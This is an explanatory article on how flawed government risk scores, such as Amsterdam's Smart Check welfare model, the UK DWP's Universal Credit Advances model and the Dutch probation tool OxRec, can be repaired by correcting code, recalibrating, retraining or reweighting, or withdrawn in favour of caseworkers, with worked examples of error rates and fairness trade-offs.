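# Flawed public-sector risk algorithms: retraining the tool or returning the decision to caseworkers

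## How a risk score enters a government decision, and the options when it is flawed

A risk score is a number computed from recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely some outcome is. Public agencies use risk scores when they have more cases than their staff can examine. Welfare offices score benefit claims for the likelihood of fraud or error, child protection agencies score reports of abuse to help decide which to follow up, and probation services score offenders to decide how closely to supervise them. A caseworker (the benefit officer, hotline screener or probation officer handling the case) normally makes the final decision.

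Some of these scores have turned out to be inaccurate or to burden some groups more than others. An agency that finds such a fault can repair the tool, stop using it and let caseworkers decide without a score, or change the procedure in some other way. The agency needs to know where in the process the fault lies, who is harmed by each kind of mistake, and what would happen to the same cases without the tool to choose sensibly.

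### One application, from form to decision

Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam tried out on social assistance applications in 2023 and then shelved, is unusually well documented. The city's own *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists the records the model used: the applicant's address and housing situation from the population register, and income, assets and any earlier social assistance from the city's income department. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code, reports in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the model used 15 facts. Gender and ethnic background were not among them.

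A model learns from past cases to predict a label, which is the outcome recorded for each case. Amsterdam took its labels from earlier investigations, in which staff had marked each application as worth investigating or not. The score therefore estimated how likely an application was to be marked worth investigating, and did not directly estimate fraud. The city conceded that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

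Each new application received a score, and the system flagged those above the city's threshold of 0.56 for closer attention. Mathematics alone can't determine where a threshold should lie. A lower threshold leads to more investigations but fewer missed cases, and the agency has to decide what balance to accept.

When the model flagged an application, an employee of the city's enforcement department checked whether it merited investigation. If it did, a second enforcement employee investigated and wrote a recommendation, and a third official, in the income department, granted, rejected or dismissed the application. Applications without a flag went straight to the income department, whose staff could still refer one for investigation if they found it suspicious. The model thus took over only the initial sorting, which caseworkers had previously done themselves.

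The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a comparable process for advances on Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. New claimants who cannot cover their bills until the first payment can ask for part of it early, and a model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record, high-risk requests go to an employee who does not see the score or learn that the model selected the case. DWP distinguishes this selection from an accusation, and stated in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer, that it uses no machine-learning model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Both agencies rely on human review after the flag, so the safeguard depends on how well staff check the flagged cases.

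### What a wrong flag and a missed case cost

DWP says in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, a press release about new checks by banks, that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". But a flag can lead to an investigation, which can harm people before anyone has found wrongdoing. In Amsterdam, investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Lighthouse Reports describes such investigations as stressful and sometimes traumatising.

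A flag may cause only a short delay. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that when staff approved a flagged request, the median payment arrived one day later. However, the people waiting have said they need the money now, and the median does not show the longest waits. A full review of an existing Universal Credit claim is more demanding. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports that claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, often documents several years old, or risk losing the benefit.

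The most serious recent British example did not involve a risk score. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, matched Child Benefit claims against Home Office travel records to find parents who had left the country, and it suspended 23,794 claims. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that HMRC had confirmed 59% of them as eligible by April 2026. Some of the travel records were unused airline bookings. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such case, in which a child had a seizure at the departure gate. Families had to prove their entitlement after their payments had stopped, so a false match did far more damage than it would have if HMRC had kept paying while it checked.

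Missed cases cost public money. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* puts benefit overpayments at £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of benefit spending. That sum includes about £1 billion that officials overpaid by mistake, which no fraud model would stop. A missed case can also hurt the claimant, because the agency may later discover the overpayment and recover it as a debt.

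Both mistakes are more serious in child protection. A wrong flag sends an investigator into the home of a family that has done nothing wrong, and can contribute to separating parents and children. A missed case leaves a child with someone who is harming them. On probation, a person whom the score wrongly rates as high-risk faces more appointments and restrictions, and so more conditions to breach. If the score is wrongly low, the next victim can be seriously harmed. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) includes a case of underestimated risk from Spain. VioGén, which the Spanish interior ministry uses to estimate whether a violent partner will attack again, rated some perpetrators too low, and women went without the protection they needed. An agency that screens for benefit fraud can reasonably let some cases through to spare honest applicants, but that trade-off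 is much harder to defend when a missed case means that a child is beaten.

### Four outcomes and three error measures

A flagging decision has four possible outcomes, because the system either flags a case or does not, and the problem is either present or absent. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent. The tool catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 97 of the 970 honest ones.

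| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 (true positives) | 97 (false positives) | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 (false negatives) | 873 (true negatives) | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Three measures of wrongful flagging use the same 97 people and divide by different totals:

- The false positive rate is the share flagged among people with nothing wrong: 97 of 970, or 10%.
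- The false positive share is the share wrongly flagged among everyone in the group: 97 of 1,000, or 9.7%.
- The false discovery rate is the share with nothing wrong among those flagged: 97 of 121, or about 80%.

Four in five of the tool's flags are wrong, even though it catches four frauds in five, leaves nine honest applicants in ten alone, and classifies 897 of the 1,000 applications correctly. The reason is the low base rate, which is the share of a group for whom the outcome is present. At 3%, honest applicants outnumber fraudulent ones by more than thirty to one, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the honest applicants produces more flags than catching four-fifths of the fraudulent ones. If 200 of the 1,000 applications were fraudulent, the same tool would catch 160 and wrongly flag 80, so only a third of its flags would be wrong. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide when the base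 rate is 3%, because a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 970 applications in 1,000 and catch no fraud.

Low base rates are normal in this field. The written answer in UK Parliament gives the current level of benefit fraud as 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in 2021–22. The Department for Work and Pensions calculates such figures as a share of money paid, so the share of claims that are fraudulent may differ. Most reviews of existing Universal Credit claims also find no payment error. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab found that 21% of these reviews turn one up, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, so about four in five do not. The department is now testing a machine-learning model to choose which claims to review.

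Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, estimates in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the Advances model scores almost a million requests a year. The department withholds the actual figure. At that volume, wrongly flagging 1% of requests would affect nearly 10,000 a year.

The invented tool may still be useful. If officials checked 121 applications at random, they would expect to find three or four frauds, whereas the tool finds 24. To find 24 at random, they would have to check about 800 applications, some 776 of them from honest people. A false discovery rate of 80% can therefore be good or bad, depending on what the agency would otherwise do.

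### What an agency can do about a flaw

The smallest repair is to correct the code or the procedure around it, as with HMRC's Child Benefit checks. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the 2024 pilot also looked at payroll records, which can show that a parent is still working in Britain, but the live version dropped that check from the early stages. HMRC confirmed 54% of the investigated matches as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout, according to figures in the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). There was no model to retrain, so the remedy was to check payroll records before stopping payments.

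Retraining means fitting the model again with changed data, labels, weights or constraints. DWP chose to retrain the Advances model after finding that it flagged some age groups more often, even though those flags were less often correct.

Moving the threshold changes how many cases the model flags without changing the model itself. In the invented example, a higher threshold might cut the wrong flags from 97 to 30 and the frauds caught from 24 to 18. The false discovery rate would fall from 80% to about 63%, but six more frauds would go undetected. Lighthouse Reports concluded that Amsterdam could easily have fixed the excess of flags in its pilot this way. However, moving the threshold does not reorder the cases, so it cannot correct a model that ranks them badly.

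An agency can also limit how it uses a score. It might exempt a group for whom the flags are rarely right, or use the score only to offer help, not to start investigations.

Other options replace the score with another way of selecting cases, such as simple rules or random checks. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, Amsterdam built a decision tree into the application form for support to self-employed people. If the applicant's answers meet the conditions and match other records, the system grants the benefit automatically. Otherwise, an employee investigates. Officials and applicants can read such rules, but a rule can be as wrong as a model, as happened with the travel records. Random checks spread the burden evenly across groups but find fraud only at the base rate.

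The agency can instead return the decision to caseworkers. In this caseworker-only process, officials make the same selection without seeing a risk score. Johnson and colleagues recount that after a state algorithm cut home-care hours in Arkansas, one disabled resident asked for it to be turned off and for people to do the assessments again.

Finally, the agency can drop the check and accept the losses, or check everyone. DWP once required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Its fairness assessment rejects both options, because fraudsters would exploit the lack of checks and universal checks would delay every honest claimant.

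### Repair, withdrawal and the comparison that decides between them

Correcting or retraining a tool, moving its threshold and narrowing its use are all repairs, because the tool stays in operation in an altered form. Johnson and colleagues contrast repair with abandonment, which they define as a decision by those with authority over an algorithm "to discontinue the process of developing, deploying, or using" it because of its actual or potential harms. They examined 40 campaigns against algorithms in many fields, 24 of which had ended in abandonment in at least one place. They sorted the outcomes into repair, no change, abandonment by the owner's choice and abandonment under law or policy. Many owners tried a repair before abandoning the algorithm, so one outcome can follow another.

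Withdrawal is a slightly wider term, covering any decision by an agency to stop using a tool, for any reason and whatever replaces it. An agency that swaps a model for a decision tree has withdrawn the model, even though a computer still does the sorting. The distinction matters because some objections would remain after any repair. Johnson and colleagues point out that a more accurate surveillance tool could still speed up the separation of families. A critic who thinks the state should not score parents at all would also object to a more accurate score.

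For most tools, though, the dispute is about results. To settle it, one has to test whether the tool does better than a named alternative, for whom, and by what measure, because "is the algorithm biased?" is too vague. Suppose that caseworkers, given the same 1,000 applications and no score, would flag 70 and find 10 frauds. Their false discovery rate would be 86%, worse than the tool's 80%, and they would miss 20 frauds, compared with the tool's 6. But they would flag only 60 honest people for investigation, compared with the tool's 97. Which process is better depends on how one weighs missed frauds against needless investigations.

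DWP sends staff a random sample of requests alongside those that its model rates as high-risk, and it calculates that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as the random sample. This comparison does not measure how well caseworkers would have done if they had chosen requests by their own judgement.

The answer also depends on the group and the measure. In the same assessment, the model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals. Staff then refused flagged requests at about the same rate for both groups, so the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was about equal. But because the model flagged non-UK nationals more often, their requests were also more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Compared with claimants aged 35 to 44, those aged 55 to 65 were flagged 2.8 times as often, and their flags were 42% less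 likely to be right.

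## Which faults retraining can correct, and how it is done

Retraining, the repair DWP chose for its Advances model, changes what a model learns from past cases. It helps when the fault comes from old or unrepresentative data, a badly chosen label, or the weight the model gives each fact. It does not fix programming errors or resolve whether the law permits a particular variable.

OxRec, a risk score that the Dutch probation service adopted in 2018, had several such faults. The main account of them is *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, for which the Dutch Justice Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the service's software, training material and records. The government sent the report to parliament on 12 February 2026, and the service stopped using OxRec the same day.

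### How OxRec arrives at a score

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in 2016. In the Dutch version, a caseworker enters 13 facts about a suspect or offender, including sex, age, length of detention, violent convictions, education, work, income, drug misuse and a neighbourhood score. The software estimates the chance that the person will reoffend within one year and within two, with a separate estimate for violent offences.

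Each answer adds a fixed number, called a parameter, to a total or subtracts one from it. In the violence estimate, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. A formula converts the total into a percentage, which determines the risk category. For reoffending in general, the risk is low below 30%, medium from 30% to 50%, and high above 50%. For violence, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%.

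The developers derived the parameters from records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each fact is associated with reoffending when the other facts stay the same. The parameter for drug misuse therefore depends on which other facts are in the model. Adding or removing a fact may mean that all the parameters need to change.

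Caseworkers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The service required it for every report advising prosecutors, judges or the prison service, and the software copied the result into the report. The Inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that referred to OxRec's estimates.

The remedy for a fault depends on where the fault lies, and only some remedies involve retraining:

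| Where the fault lies | Example | Remedy | Retraining needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | OxRec's formulas for two groups changed places | Correct and test the software | No |
| General level of the scores | OxRec's estimates were too high for the Dutch population | Recalibrate | No |
| Training data | OxRec learned from old Swedish prison records | Fit the model to recent Dutch cases | Yes |
| Definition of a variable | "Work" includes volunteering in the Netherlands but did not in Sweden | Restore the old definition, or fit the model to the new one | Only with the new definition |
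| Missing variable | OxRec has no entry for severe mental illness | Record the illness, or refit the model without it | Only if it stays out |
| Possible proxy | Neighbourhood and income | Remove it, or justify it in law | Yes, if the agency removes it |
| Label | A health-care model predicted costs instead of illness | Choose another outcome | Yes |
| Threshold | A tool flags too many honest people | Raise the threshold | No |

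### Errors in the code

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found three errors in the probation service's own software. The most serious was that it swapped the formulas for prisoners and people who were not in prison. OxRec therefore underestimated the risk for prisoners and overestimated it for everyone else. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that nearly half of former prisoners come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people after community service or probation supervision.

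The software's estimate of general reoffending also used the wrong parameter for drug misuse, 0.512 instead of 0.571. In a Cox model, this lowers the estimated rate of reoffending among people who misuse drugs by about 6%. A risk that should have been 40% would come out at about 38%. This difference matters mainly for people close to a threshold.

The remaining error was that the software treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison. Because the formulas were swapped, these people received the prisoners' formula anyway, so the two errors cancelled out. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula. This is a good reason to check the whole program after a repair, not just the changed line.

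To measure the combined effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each set twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it. For general reoffending, the category was wrong in 21% of the sets, too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%. When the software underestimated the risk, the average error was 4.9 percentage points, but some errors exceeded 15 points. For violent reoffending, the category was wrong in 6% of the sets, because the two formulas differ less.

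Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) reports that the service may have misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its advice, but the simulation can't support that claim. It counted every set of answers once, however rare among real offenders, so the true share of wrong categories may be higher or lower than 21%. It is also uncertain whether most real errors were underestimates. Three of the four detention lengths on the form are six months or more, which may give long-term prisoners, whose estimated risk the swap lowered, far more weight in the simulation than they have in the real caseload.

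The 21% also measures departures from the developers' design, not whether predictions matched what people later did. A correctly programmed OxRec would still misjudge many people. Correcting the code would remove only part of the difference, because the simulation included the effect of two variables that the service had left out.

None of the three code errors required retraining. The correct formulas and parameters were available in a scientific publication, so the service could copy them into the software and test it on cases with known answers. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service undid the swap in autumn 2025. It has promised to verify the entire program before it uses OxRec again.

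### Scores that are too high across the board

Before adopting OxRec, the service asked its developers to test it on the records of 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The model considerably overestimated how many would reoffend. The developers then recalibrated the model, which means adjusting its scores to match how often the outcome actually occurred. They multiplied everyone's predicted risk by the same factor and left the Swedish parameters unchanged.

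Recalibration is quick, and it works if the model overestimates everyone's risk to the same degree. It can't correct errors that differ between groups. Suppose a model gives 200 people a 40% risk of reoffending. Of the 100 who misuse drugs, 40 reoffend, but only 20 of the other 100 do. The observed rate is 30%, so the developers multiply every score by 0.75. The average is now right, but the score, which was correct for the people who misuse drugs, is now ten points too low for them and ten points too high for the others.

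Multiplying every score by the same number also leaves their order unchanged. Researchers often measure how well a model ranks people with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid reports that OxRec's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden but only 0.68 in the Netherlands, a drop from "reasonable" to "limited" on the scale the Inspectorate uses. The service could not have recovered the difference by multiplying the scores.

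### Data and definitions from another population

The Swedish records described prisoners, but the Dutch service also applied OxRec to offenders outside prison and to suspects who had not been convicted. The Dutch people in the validation study had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners, yet they reoffended less. Drug use and violent offences may therefore relate to reoffending differently in the two populations, and only new parameters can reflect that.

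The definitions of 11 of the 13 variables also differed. In the Swedish data, a person counted as having work if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch caseworkers also counted volunteering and caring for one's children. If unpaid activity protects people from reoffending less than a job does, the Swedish parameter lowers Dutch volunteers' risk scores too much. The service could return to the Swedish definition without retraining the tool. If it believes its own definition describes people's lives better, it has to estimate a new parameter.

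The Dutch version lacked two variables from the original model. The service left out migration background to avoid treating people differently by ethnicity. The developers instead gave everyone 30.75% of the parameter for a migration background, since that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one. They also had no Dutch data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the Dutch version scored everyone as if they had no such illness, and caseworkers could not enter one. This lowered the scores of severely ill people, even though the developers had designed OxRec to raise them.

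The Inspectorate explains that this way of filling gaps is normal when researchers estimate risks for a whole population, but leads to errors when an agency scores individuals. To remove a variable properly, the agency has to refit all the other parameters. It could have done this by retraining OxRec on the Dutch validation data or on the cases it had collected since 2018. In a single recent year, it used OxRec more times than there were prisoners in the Swedish data.

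Retraining would start with assessments at least two years old, because the model predicts reoffending over two years. The developers would add the recorded reoffending, estimate new parameters on most of the cases and keep the rest, preferably the most recent, for testing. They would check the AUC on the test cases and compare the predicted risks with actual reoffending. They would have to do this separately for prisoners, suspects and other groups of interest, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group. But even recent Dutch records would be incomplete, because people the court locked up on the service's advice had little opportunity to reoffend.

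### Neighbourhood and income

Leaving out migration background did not settle whether OxRec discriminates. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck pointed out that some neighbourhoods have relatively many residents with a migration background, so the neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The service replied that it asked nobody about ethnicity, and the minister replied that the score reflected socio-economic status. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid notes that neither explained why a measure of socio-economic status could not also be a proxy for ethnicity.

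Retraining can make a proxy stronger. If migration background predicted reoffending in the training data and developers refit the model without it, neighbourhood and income can take over part of its effect. The refitted model may be both more accurate and more discriminatory. Developers can check for this by comparing its scores for people with and without a migration background, but they need data on migration background to do so.

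They can also retrain the model without the suspect variables and measure how much accuracy it loses. Nobody had done this for OxRec. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality. It accepts such variables only if they substantially improve the model, no reasonable alternative exists, and the benefits outweigh the harm. The service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying it had "minimal impact", changing the estimates by 0 to 2% on average. But this is a reason to remove the score, because a variable that hardly changes the estimates can't improve them much.

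The effect of removing income is unknown. If OxRec were much less accurate without it, the service would have to decide whether the gain in accuracy from using income justified the burden on people with a migration background, and retraining would not resolve that question. The Inspectorate concluded that the service had not met the conditions for using the two variables and that their use was therefore prohibited. The government was more cautious, telling the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, that such distinctions can be justified under strict conditions and that the service is investigating possibly discriminatory elements of OxRec.

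### Reweighting past cases

Sometimes the facts in the model are acceptable, but the past decisions from which it learns put one group at a disadvantage. Reweighting tries to offset this by letting some past cases count for more and others for less. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed the following weight:

w(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

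P(group) is the group's share of all cases, P(label) is the label's share, and P(group, label) is the share of cases that have both. If group and label were unrelated, the share with both would equal the product of the other two, and every weight would be 1. A weight below 1 means the combination is more common than it would be if the two were unrelated, and a weight above 1 means it is less common.

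In a hypothetical set of 200 past benefit applications, half come from group A and half from group B. Caseworkers marked 60 applications from group A and 40 from group B as worth investigating, so half of all the applications are marked. The 60 marked applications from group A make up 30% of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3, or 0.83. The 40 unmarked ones make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2, or 1.25. In group B, each marked application gets a weight of 1.25 and each unmarked one 0.83.

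| Past cases | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Group A, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

During retraining, the computer multiplies the error on each case by its weight. Within group A, an error on an unmarked application now counts one and a half times as much as an error on a marked one. Suppose the model's only input is a postcode that matches group membership exactly. The unweighted model would give everyone in group A a score of 60% and everyone in group B a score of 40%, while the weighted model would give everyone 50%.

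Whether that is an improvement depends on why the labels differed. If caseworkers had marked group A too readily, reweighting removes the excess from the overall rates, but it doesn't identify which 10 or 20 applications they marked wrongly, and the model still learns from those. If group A really did have more applications worth investigating, the weights hide a true difference, and the new scores are too low for group A and too high for group B. The formula produces the same weights in either case. A real model also uses many facts at once, so balanced training data do not guarantee balanced flags, as Amsterdam found when it tried its reweighted welfare model on new applications.

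### Constraints and group thresholds

Developers can also build the desired balance into the fitting. Fitting normally finds the parameters that produce the smallest total error. A group constraint restricts the search to parameters that keep a certain difference between groups within a limit, for example false positive rates that differ by no more than two percentage points.

A softer version adds a penalty, so that the computer minimises

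total error + λ × difference between the groups

where λ is a number that the developers choose. Suppose that one set of parameters makes 100 errors with a difference of eight percentage points between the groups, and another makes 110 errors with a difference of one point. If λ is 0, the model ignores the difference and the first set wins. If λ is 2, the first set scores 116 and the second 112, so the second wins. By setting λ at 2, the developers have decided that closing the gap by one point is worth two extra errors. This is a policy choice, and it should not be left to whoever happens to write the software.

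Training a model with a fairness constraint requires data on group membership, but the finished model can score people without it. The choice of fairness measure also matters, because equalising false positive rates between groups may increase another difference, such as the one between their false discovery rates.

The agency can pursue the same aim without retraining by setting a different threshold for each group. Suppose a threshold of 0.50 flags 15% of honest applicants in group A and 8% in group B. Raising the threshold for group A to 0.60 might lower its false positive rate to 8% too. The agency would then miss more fraud in group A, and it would have to know each applicant's group when making the decision. It would also flag a group B applicant who scored 0.55 but not a group A applicant with the same score. That is much harder to defend to a court or to the applicant than moving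 a single threshold for everyone.

Labels such as low, medium and high can mislead even if the thresholds are defensible. The probation service also uses Static-99R, a score for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. "High" starts at a risk of 19.6% on Static-99R but at 50% for general reoffending on OxRec. The service's software does not show caseworkers the Static-99R percentage, so they can easily assume that "high" means the same on both tools. The remedy is to show them the percentage.

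### Predicting the wrong outcome

A model with sound code, recent data and balanced groups can still predict the wrong thing. The best-known example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The score's label was the patient's future health-care costs, which seemed reasonable because very ill people tend to need expensive treatment.

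The researchers compared risk scores with medical records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so their scores understated how sick they were.

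The hospital already had a better label in its own records, so reweighting would have been an indirect fix here. The researchers trained new models on the same patients. When a model predicted the number of active chronic conditions instead of costs, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14% to 27%.

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and found the same pattern. This extends the finding beyond one hospital, although the manufacturer was checking its own product. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined illness and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%. That figure describes a change in the scores, not in who received care or whether their health improved.

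An agency can copy this remedy only if it records something closer to what it wants to know. A welfare office might replace the label "a caseworker thought this worth investigating" with "an investigation found an overpayment". The new label would depend less on the first caseworker's impression, but it would exist only for applications that somebody had investigated. A label for deliberate fraud would be closer still to what the office wants to know, but there would be fewer cases to learn from, and officials would have to judge people's intentions.

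### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who took part in the health-care study, drew a broader conclusion in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). He compared the study with an earlier experiment in which he and Marianne Bertrand sent nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more replies. Detecting this bias took a large, laborious experiment, which offered no obvious way to change how the employers chose. In the health-care study, the researchers examined the score using existing records and soon had a prototype of a better one.

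Mullainathan had made the underlying argument with Kleinberg, Ludwig and Sunstein in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). An official who decides to investigate one family and not another may not know why, or may not want to say. A model's developers choose a label, a set of facts and a collection of past cases, and they can record each choice. An auditor can then change one fact about a case, run it again and see whether the score changes. A correction to the model reaches every office at once, whereas training thousands of caseworkers is slow and may not change their decisions. The argument holds only if the agency keeps the records and lets others examine them.

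When the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid examined OxRec, it found a parameter that was wrong by 0.059 and worked out how the errors affected 2.9 million sets of answers. But the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says it is impossible to establish whether caseworkers would have given different advice with correct scores, because no one can reconstruct a human judgement afterwards.

But a model that experts can inspect offers little protection if the agency employs nobody to inspect it, and for years no one inspected OxRec. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, Van Bruggen (2026), the responsible state secretary, confirmed that the service had used OxRec since 2018. The software errors were there from the beginning. The service tested the software too little, did not repeat its validation and put no single person or body in charge of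 the scores. Three organisations carry out Dutch probation work, and each had only part of the expertise. Van Dijck's warning in 2020 led to a public reply but no measurement.

Because the tool is controlled centrally, one correction changes every future score, but a swapped formula had also affected every score for seven years. A caseworker who confused prisoners with suspects would have made errors only in their own files. Human errors would not necessarily have come to light sooner, though, because probation officers often never learn whether the people they assessed went on to reoffend.

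The repair has also been slower than one might expect from the argument. The Inspectorate informed the directors in July 2025, and the service corrected the swap that autumn. The Inspectorate thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the service could not quickly repair all the software errors, although the service had warned that a suspension would seriously disrupt its work. The pause began in February 2026, after preparations with prosecutors, courts and the prison service. Caseworkers now advise without OxRec, and a colleague may check their assessment. The ministry still wants to bring OxRec back after the repairs, for efficiency and consistency. It expected to update parliament in autumn 2026, but by early October there was no public sign of a decision to resume or abandon OxRec.

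The service would probably have found the worst error much earlier if it had compared predicted with recorded reoffending each year, separately for prisoners and for everyone else. This simple check, which does not require reading the code, should have shown more prisoners reoffending than predicted and fewer of the others. The Inspectorate recommends regular validation and retraining, and a check of the software after every change. When the Inspectorate investigated, the service had no plans for regular validation, but its repair programme now includes an evaluation protocol.

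## Amsterdam's test of a retrained welfare model

Amsterdam's Smart Check is about as close as any public case comes to a direct test of retraining. Unlike the Dutch probation service, the city checked its model for unequal errors before using it on anyone. It found some, retrained the model by reweighting past cases, and in 2023 used the new version to sort real applications for social assistance. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before they introduce an algorithm.

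Lighthouse Reports obtained several versions of the model, but European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records. The newsroom therefore wrote the tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers. However, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

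### What the city built

City staff began designing Smart Check in 2019. Under the existing process, more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story that Lighthouse Reports produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city hoped the model would flag fewer applicants than caseworkers did and find errors in a larger share of those it flagged. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

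The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. Like OxRec, it adds up a separate contribution from each fact, and sometimes from pairs of facts. But it learns a curve rather than a fixed number for each fact. For example, the effect of an applicant's assets can rise over one range and fall over another. Staff can plot the curves and see which facts pushed an application over the threshold of 0.56.

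The 15 variables included the applicant's total assets, the number of addresses on file and whether the applicant had applied for or received benefits before. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes because they were a likely proxy for ethnicity.

Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. More than half of these cases were labeled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The gap arose because the city had no labels for people it had not investigated. The model therefore learned to distinguish among cases that had mostly already looked suspicious to someone, but then had to sort a population in which most cases had not.

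### The first model

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | What it means | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
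| Share flagged | Of everyone in the group, the share the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Of everyone in the group, the share it wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of those with nothing to investigate, the share it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flagged, the share with nothing to investigate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

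Three of the four measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants. The model flagged them about one and a half times as often as Dutch applicants, and among people with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, so an official who looked only at how reliable the flags were would have concluded that the model treated Dutch applicants worse.

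The levels in the table are a poor guide to what an ordinary applicant would have faced, because they imply that 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating, many times the share that caseworkers normally flagged. They also imply that the model caught about 59% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating but only 44% of the Dutch ones, so it was more likely to miss Dutch applicants with errors in their papers.

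The city decided to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that each group should carry an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with the model's efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it made the problem look smaller. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 29% more often than Dutch ones on the city's measure, compared with 70% more often on the false positive rate. The false positive share divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating, and these were more common among non-Dutch applicants. If the labels are right, equal false positive shares of 13.7% would still have given a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one.

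The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, a much wider gap than between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

### The caseworkers' errors

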